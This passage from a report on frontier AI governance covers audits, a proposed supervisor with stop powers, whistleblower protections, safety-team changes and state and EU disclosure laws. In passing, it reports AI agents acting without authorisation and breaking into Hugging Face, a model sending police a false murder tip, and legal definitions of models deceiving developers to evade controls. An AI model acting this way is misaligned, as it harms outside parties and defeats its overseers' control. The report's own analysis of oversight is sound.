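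A more ambitious plan came from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They would have auditors examine the whole company, including its computer security and how it makes safety decisions, rather than one model at a time. They define four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it means | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company provides | Yes |
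| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Auditors take still less for granted | No |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

At the first or second level, a company determined to mislead its auditors can therefore succeed even if they are honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. This body would partly serve the same purpose as the engineers who repeated the measurements in Gujarat.

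Brundage and his colleagues don't settle how auditors should be paid, and call only for urgent research into alternatives to fees from the audited company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry together set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding. This would improve on separate contracts if the companies could not withhold money from evaluators they disliked. Several of Brundage's colleagues on the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably receive some of the new work. Payment is becoming a more pressing problem because laws will soon require audits, and Gujarat also started with a legal duty to hire an auditor.

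### Internal audit

A company can also have its own employees check its controls. These internal auditors report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they review, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Listed companies and banks normally have internal auditors, but there is little evidence of such checks on safety governance at frontier AI companies.

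The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, begins by listing the company's risks and the systems and procedures meant to control them. The executive uses this list to propose a plan of audits for the coming months, which the board approves. Auditors then collect evidence on whether each control works and report their findings to the board. At OpenAI, they could check whether reports to the Safety Advisory Group include every test the staff ran, or whether anyone released a model before the group had finished its review.

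Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's governance. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, and the results quickly go out of date as people find new ways to misuse models. A governance audit, such as a review of who can approve a release, is cheaper and stays accurate for longer, but it can't show whether the model is dangerous. They see advantages in having a permanent audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive can restrict the most sensitive material to employees, while the outsiders make the findings more credible.

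Internal auditors work at the company all year and may see things that outsiders would not think to ask for. But the company employs them, so they depend on the board to protect them from the chief executive. That protection is weak where the chief executive controls the board, as Musk does at SpaceX. OpenAI could have its auditors report to the foundation's safety committee, whose chair has no seat on the company's board. Whoever the auditors report to, their findings stay inside the company unless someone decides to publish them.

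### A supervisor with the power to stop

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that bank supervisors, unlike the evaluators, have pay that the bank cannot stop, a known procedure for escalating concerns, and the power to act at the end of it. They propose giving evaluators all three.

Rosenbacke and colleagues outline an independent body that would run a pooled fund, so that no AI company would pay its own supervisor. All participating companies would contribute, and no contributor would supply more than 20% of the body's money. A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the early steps work only if everyone believes the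 later ones could follow. Companies usually answer questions faster when the person asking can stop a launch.

The stop authority would cover a short, published list of actions: starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person holding this authority would not report to the chief executive. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the company could appeal quickly.

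| Question | Embedded evaluators in late 2026 | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The company | Not the company alone, which also could not dismiss the holder of the stop |
| Who pays? | Varies; METR took no payment from Anthropic | A pooled fund |
| Who sets the scope? | The company and the evaluator agree on it | A contract and a published list of actions |
| What may they see? | Employee-like access at Anthropic; narrower access at OpenAI | Everything an employee could, with any exceptions made public |
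| Who controls publication? | The evaluator, subject to redactions | The supervisor, who must give reasons for withholding anything |
| What follows a disagreement? | The evaluator can publish it | Set steps, ending in a possible stop |

The supervisor could start under a contract, without a new law. One precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its own members before the United States had a central bank and expelled those that failed. But a contract is weakest when stopping would be most expensive for the company, because the company might prefer to withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and expect that lasting oversight will need legislation. They also propose that the requirement to stop take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign would not have to stop while its competitors carried on.

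Even a supervisor with these powers needs time to use them, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want two numbers published for each new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the independent body defined in advance. The supervisor would measure both times, since a company could make its figures look better by starting the first measurement late or ending the second early.

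Suppose a company finishes a new model every 110 days, but its only review team needs 150 days for each. The team finishes reviewing the first model 150 days after it is ready, and falls another 40 days behind with each one after that. It finishes reviewing the fifth model 310 days after that model was ready, and by then the company has built two more. A second team would prevent this backlog, but it would not help if the seventh model repeated a fault in the fifth that nobody had yet found.

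Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt" and consider it more important than the ratio of the two numbers. There is no ratio at which a company becomes unsafe, because a review's length doesn't show its quality. They want each company to announce in advance which questions about one model it must settle before it starts or releases the next. METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the delays involved. METR published its view of the company's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date its assessment covered.

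### Expertise, secrets, delay and the failure at Credit Suisse

AI companies can reasonably object that few outsiders understand their systems well enough to supervise them. The investigators at OpenAI clearly lacked the time and staff for the job. But the one METR employee who examined Anthropic's monitoring found faults that its engineers had missed, so outsiders don't need to know more than the company about everything. The shortage of qualified outsiders does make independence harder, because many people who could do the work have worked for an AI company or would like to. A long waiting period between working for an AI company and evaluating one would reduce conflicts of interest, but also the number of applicants.

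The worry about leaks is strongest when the same organisation works at two competitors, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work and limiting what they can take out of the building. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a leaked training method might be worth billions. Still, nuclear plants, banks and drug factories already admit inspectors, and the risk of leaks is a better reason to restrict what evaluators take away or publish than to keep them out.

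Reviews will delay some releases, which hurts people who would have benefited from having a model sooner. Evaluators who follow a model through its training should cause less delay than a team that first sees it the week before launch, because they can do much of their work while the company is still building it. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that companies may give evaluators' findings too little weight in their decisions. If no review ever delayed a release, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether the company was paying attention to the findings.

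The collapse of Credit Suisse suggests that giving regulators stronger powers would not be enough. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action. The bank still collapsed in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a competitor, UBS, over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest. After the collapse, FINMA asked for more powers, including the power to fine banks.

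Officials have good reasons to delay withdrawing a very large bank's licence, because doing so could cause the collapse they want to prevent. An AI supervisor might similarly hesitate to halt the main product of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in future commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the supervisor to record its decisions not to act as well as its orders, and would have someone review them. They also propose a short emergency stop, which may help more because an unsure supervisor could halt a release for a few days without threatening the company's survival.

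## Staff warnings that do not reach anyone who can act

A supervisor can halt a dangerous release only if someone tells them about the danger in time, and employees are often the first to notice it. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw AI agents using the internet without authorisation, about two months before the company understood what it meant. Employees also know which tests a team dropped, and whether people follow the published safety procedure when a deadline is close. Outsiders rarely see warnings that fail to reach anyone who can act, but they can look for conditions that make such failures likely.

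### Who exposed large corporate frauds

The best evidence of how much employees matter comes from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with over $750 million in assets. They began with shareholders' lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

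| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Employees therefore exposed more frauds than the auditors the companies paid to check their accounts. Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers had to look for it. The employees' true share may be higher, since the study credited the media whenever an employee secretly tipped off a journalist.

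Money also encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether the rewards also attracted baseless claims, and found frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

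Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed, though that figure is based on only about 17 people. The study found no evidence that the legal protections Congress introduced after Enron's collapse had encouraged more employees to come forward, but its data ended two years after the law passed.

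A count of exposed frauds can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. They looked at Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had to find new auditors and faced suspicious investors and journalists after the firm collapsed. Suppose fraud had been equally common at these companies and others, but the added scrutiny exposed three times as many frauds among the same number of companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then be catching at most a third of fraud.

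AI employees have the same inside knowledge, but their warnings are harder to prove. Fraud is illegal and usually leaves false accounts behind. A company that releases a model too early may break no law, and the evidence may be a disagreement between two experts about a test result. AI employees also have no equivalent of the healthcare reward when the government has lost no money. Many own shares in their company, so they may lose a lot if their warnings damage its reputation.

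### Five signs of a blocked warning

| Sign | What outsiders can look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that forbid criticism | Exit agreements, especially if pay or shares depend on signing | Both sides wanted to end a private dispute |
| No channel past management | A policy under which managers decide what the directors hear | Directors already talk to staff informally |
| Retaliation | Dismissal or demotion soon after a warning | Real misconduct or poor work |
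| A safety team dissolved or moved under product leaders | Who now does each of its tasks, and whom they report to | Safety staff can influence projects earlier |
| A cluster of departures with stated reasons | Dates, reasons and the departure rate in other teams | Better offers, or a colleague's new company |

A non-disparagement agreement can stop a former employee from criticising the company even when everything they say is already public. This makes it much harder to justify as a protection for trade secrets than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which covers secrets such as training methods.

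### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence, which helps explain why outsiders took so long to find out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and risked losing about $2 million. This was 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

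In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. The next month, other insiders asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which they said appeared to require staff to get permission before contacting regulators.

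Companies have since changed some of these practices. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. That October, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The Information reported that both companies had also lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which includes such protections, in September 2025.

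### What the companies' policies promise

| Company | Is the policy public? | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; revised in January 2026 | Anonymous reporting line; staff may go to authorities without telling the company |
| Anthropic | Partly, since December 2025 | Covers concerns about its safety framework; promises internal and external reviews of how the policy works |
| Google | Only its code of conduct | Reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, for employees and the extended workforce |
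| Meta | Only its code of conduct | The code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot obtain |
| xAI | No | The company discloses only that a policy exists |

*Position in early 2026.*

The entries for Google and Meta draw on Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI found that Google, Meta and xAI had still not published full policies after OpenAI's revision. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is a small thing to ask of a company, since the policy contains no trade secrets. Even so, The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

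OpenAI's (2026) published policy treats reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If an employee reports an AI safety concern, such as a weak safeguard, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then pass the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation.

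There is a good argument for the difference, because whether a safeguard is strong enough is often a matter of judgement, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule the engineers. But an employee who thinks the chief executive made a reckless decision could be told that the chief executive was the right person to make it. The policy does not give staff a way to take concerns directly to the safety committee, which can stop a release. Compliance staff, who work for the company, decide whether the committee hears about a concern.

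Employees may also distrust such channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. People with bad experiences are probably more willing to talk to AIWI, so these interviews can't show how common the distrust is.

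Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this kind of hesitation with the andon cord at Toyota, which any worker may pull to stop the production line without punishment. That standard is hard for an AI company to match, because halting a training run can cause weeks of delay, compared with minutes for an assembly line. The company could still let any employee put a question to the safety committee, which would cause very little delay.

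### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, which gives some warnings a route past management.

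The protection has two large gaps. The first is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributed this narrow eligibility to late amendments. A product engineer who happened to discover that a colleague had switched off a safeguard might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

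The other gap is how large a danger must be to count. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted that a model would escape its test environment and break into a company like Hugging Face might have struggled to show that the damage would be that great.

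Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. Congress had passed none of these by late August.

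Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals. It would compensate people who suffer retaliation but would not pay people for coming forward. Judging by the healthcare figures, rewards can matter a great deal. They would be difficult to design for AI, though, because a reward in a fraud case can be a share of the money recovered, while a warning that prevents an accident may not recover any.

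### Two disputed sets of dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, and the same uncertainty would make it hard for OpenAI to prove it was not.

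That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after signing a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). All three dispute this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. One, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Another, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

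Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, thinks OpenAI is policing its safety staff instead of itself. OpenAI's side is harder to assess because it has not published its evidence, though it may have a duty to protect the employees' privacy. A company that admits evaluators can also reasonably decide which secrets its staff may share with them. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI had put those limits in writing, when it began looking into the three researchers, and whether colleagues who shared similar information kept their jobs.

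The case also exposes a gap in protection for employees who report problems to evaluators under the new system. OpenAI's policy protects reports to outside authorities such as regulators and Congress, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and certain people inside the company. A nonprofit evaluator belongs to none of these groups, so an employee who tells one about a problem without permission may be committing misconduct under the company's rules, even if the evaluator works in the same building.

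### OpenAI's reorganised safety teams

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites a Wired report that he left after a reorganisation that brought safety and research closer together. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

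Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. He also told employees that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. The faster pace is a sensible reason to involve safety staff early, but it is also a reason to worry about whom they report to, since a research leader who wants to finish the next model has an interest in a favourable safety assessment.

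A second change came at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said they all report to Jain, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

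The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether this arrangement is still a team. Detecting danger depends more on whether the same number of people still do the work and whether someone compares risks across areas. A model that is only moderately good at biology and at hacking might be more dangerous than a specialist in either field would conclude alone. Constantin's original article argued that no single team could now see the risks in all areas together. According to OpenAI, Jain can, but this depends on how much time and staff she has.

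The timing looks suspicious, because the reported break-up came weeks after the Hugging Face breach and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Heidecke's departure fits that suspicion less well, because news of it appeared on 10 July, ten days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible for the breach. He can't have been leaving in protest at that discovery, and he is not known to have given a safety reason.

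In September Jain explained OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. This is some evidence that the safety function survived, since staff under the new structure could evidently still report bad results and have management act on them. We can't tell from one decision whether they would succeed if the model looked safer and shelving it meant a larger commercial loss.

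### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". By 9 September his announcement on X had more than 115 million views. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he was reacting to three years at Anthropic, but he had worked there for only four months, after working at OpenAI.

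He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it's unlikely that he was trying to promote the company, a motive critics often suspect when AI employees talk about extinction. He did still own shares in OpenAI, a competitor. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make a prediction more accurate.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His resignation is therefore a warning about the industry's incentives and only weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic had ignored a particular concern. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have mistaken it for a whistleblower's disclosure.

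The response from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, may be more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. He stayed at the company. If senior staff can say this openly, Anthropic probably tolerates a lot of criticism. A harder test would be a junior employee criticising a specific release that managers wanted to defend.

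### Separating a signal from ordinary turnover

Talented researchers change jobs often, so a few departures in quick succession mean little by themselves. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff and 15% of them leave in an ordinary year, at random times. The chance that three or more leave in the same calendar month at least once that year is about 27%. If four companies have teams like this, the chance that at least one has such a month is about 71%. Innocent clusters are even more common than this because colleagues sometimes leave together to found a company.

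Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. To tell whether that was unusual, an outsider would need each company's departure rates for safety staff and for other researchers. AI companies don't publish these figures. Professional networking profiles allow a rough estimate, but people update them late and describe their jobs inconsistently.

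Without good data on departure rates, the reasons people give for leaving matter more. "I want to spend more time on my own research" could explain almost any departure. A statement that managers cut a test from three weeks to three days is much stronger evidence, because other employees can confirm or deny it. Similar accounts from people who left separately count for more than a joint statement. Someone who leaves without giving a reason may have none to give, or may have signed an agreement not to discuss it.

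What happens to the person's job after they leave also matters. If the company quickly appoints a successor with the same staff and authority, it may have preserved the function. If it leaves the post empty or divides the work among people with other priorities, fewer people may notice the next problem. Jain's appointment and her later role therefore matter more than Heidecke's departure.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described leading researchers organising inside the frontier companies that autumn. Public dissent by current employees shows that they can speak, even if it makes the company look troubled. Outsiders have more reason to worry about a company whose employees criticise it only after they leave.

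### Why silence is ambiguous

Employees may be silent because they have no complaints, because managers dealt with their complaints, or because they are afraid. They also may not know that a colleague on another team has seen the same problem. How much an outsider can learn from their silence depends on how likely they would be to speak if something were wrong.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious safety problem. If frightened staff would reveal a real problem only 30% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no problem, a year of silence would lower that chance to only about 16%. If staff felt safe enough to reveal a real problem 90% of the time, a silent year would lower it to about 3%, even if false alarms became four times as common. Protecting whistleblowers therefore helps an honest company too, because its employees' silence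 gives outsiders better evidence that it isn't hiding a serious problem.

The number of internal reports needs to be interpreted with the same care. AIWI cites a 2020 study at George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, perhaps because managers learned about problems while they could still fix them. The study can't rule out that better-run companies encourage more reporting. Still, a company that boasts of having received no complaints may have a hotline that nobody uses.

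AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they respond, and how many of the people who made reports later leave. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. No frontier AI company does, although Anthropic's promise to review its own system could produce the necessary figures. The departure rate among staff who made reports would be especially useful if the company also published the rate for other staff.

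## What officials can force companies to disclose

No frontier AI company publishes how many warnings its staff raise, because no law requires it to. Officials can obtain some other facts by requiring regular reports, demanding particular documents, ordering an inspection, or gathering evidence through a lawsuit. Much of what they obtain stays confidential, so a law can help officials learn more about a company without informing the public.

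### Routine reports to the states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risks from models they use internally.

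The most useful duty for anyone studying a company's governance requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But one sentence about competition would probably count as a justification, and the developer doesn't have to reveal who approved or opposed the change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's SB 53 but is a little more demanding. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle their risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they approach them. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, at least 5% of it. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%.

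OpenAI's list would therefore include its foundation, which owns 26%, but Anthropic's might be empty, since even Amazon owns only 14.6%. The higher threshold makes some sense because US securities law already requires large holders of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. But that rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, so it could miss a supplier that owns a large stake without votes, as Google does at Anthropic.

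Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Some of its duties start in 2027, but companies have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because the large developers operate in all three states.

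| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| If someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
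| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | The AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

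### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. The definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a term with the same high threshold as in SB 53's whistleblower rules. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

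The best-known incidents of 2026 fit this definition poorly. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion threshold. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if its agents had deceived it in the way the law describes, and whether they did is debatable. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police was clearly too minor to qualify. A year without reports to California would therefore be weak evidence that companies control their models well.

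New York and Illinois do set a better starting point for the deadline than California. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, so a company could gain time by investigating slowly. In the other two states, the 72 hours can start once the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. An official could argue that a company already had the necessary facts in its logs and should have understood them sooner.

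All three states exempt these reports from public-records laws, and officials will publish only anonymised totals, starting with California's in January 2027. The totals will have to be vague, because only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under the full set of duties and details could identify them. For example, if California announces two incidents, readers won't know whether one company had both.

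The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or $1 million about every 12 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that much annual turnover would be about $1 billion. A state fine could still hurt the company more than its size suggests, because it would publicly establish that the company had broken the law. Both California and New York can fine a large developer for ignoring its own framework or making a misleading statement about it, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable.

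### Reports to the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, along with harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A code of practice published in 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. Companies don't have to follow the code if they can show that they comply with the act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

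The code addresses governance more directly than the state laws do. Signatories must document who oversees, manages and checks serious risks at each level of the company, including the board. They must also send the AI Office a report on each advanced model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. An official who reads both documents can ask whether the people named as responsible actually made the decision to accept those risks. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

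Reporting under the act did not alert European officials to the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). OpenAI may not have broken any rule, because the act mainly concerns models on the European market and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until two weeks after Hugging Face revealed the attack.

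### Listing documents and the complaint about xAI

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus with the SEC. The agency's staff read it, send questions, and later publish the questions and the company's answers. They check whether investors have the information they need, not whether the company is well run. Still, these filings are largely how the public learned about the share classes at SpaceX and Anthropic and the size of Anthropic's commitments to suppliers. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important, and the SEC can bring its own case.

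On 16 June 2026, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's prospectus left out key facts about xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had bought xAI in February in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Most of xAI's co-founders then left by late March, and Musk wrote on social media that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The prospectus mentioned neither the departures nor the rebuilding. It also did not discuss whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, which means checking whether they have lost so much value that the company must record a loss.

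SOC's argument is reasonable, because the value of an AI company depends heavily on a few researchers. But the departures and Musk's post were already public, and SpaceX had warned in general terms about personnel changes, so a court might decide that investors had enough information. SOC was also not neutral, since it owned no SpaceX stock and had previously cautioned investors against buying it.

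The SEC declined to comment, and the complaint remains an allegation. It came four days after SpaceX listed its shares and raised $75 billion. The SEC could still act against SpaceX if it agreed with SOC, but investors had already bought the shares.

Companies have some control over when they make the disclosures a prospectus requires, because they choose when to list. Ten state attorneys general want the SEC to examine Sam Altman's business dealings. In late September, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That may be a responsible reason to wait, but the delay also postpones the public filing in which OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with its executives' businesses.

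### Documents on demand

A routine report covers what a legislature thought to ask for years earlier, and the company chooses the wording. An investigator with the power to demand documents can ask about one decision and read what employees wrote at the time. For example, as Basu noted, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An investigator with this power could obtain those warnings and find out who had answered them.

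The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October, the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand (a kind of subpoena) of more than 50 pages. According to a source who spoke to Curi at Axios, the FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to make top executives testify and send demands to outside AI organisations.

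The FTC has good reason to ask for marketing as well as incident records, because a deception case depends on the difference between what a company told customers and what it knew. But the agency's interest in governance is only indirect. If OpenAI's board had failed to question a reckless decision but nobody had misled or harmed a consumer, the FTC would probably have no case.

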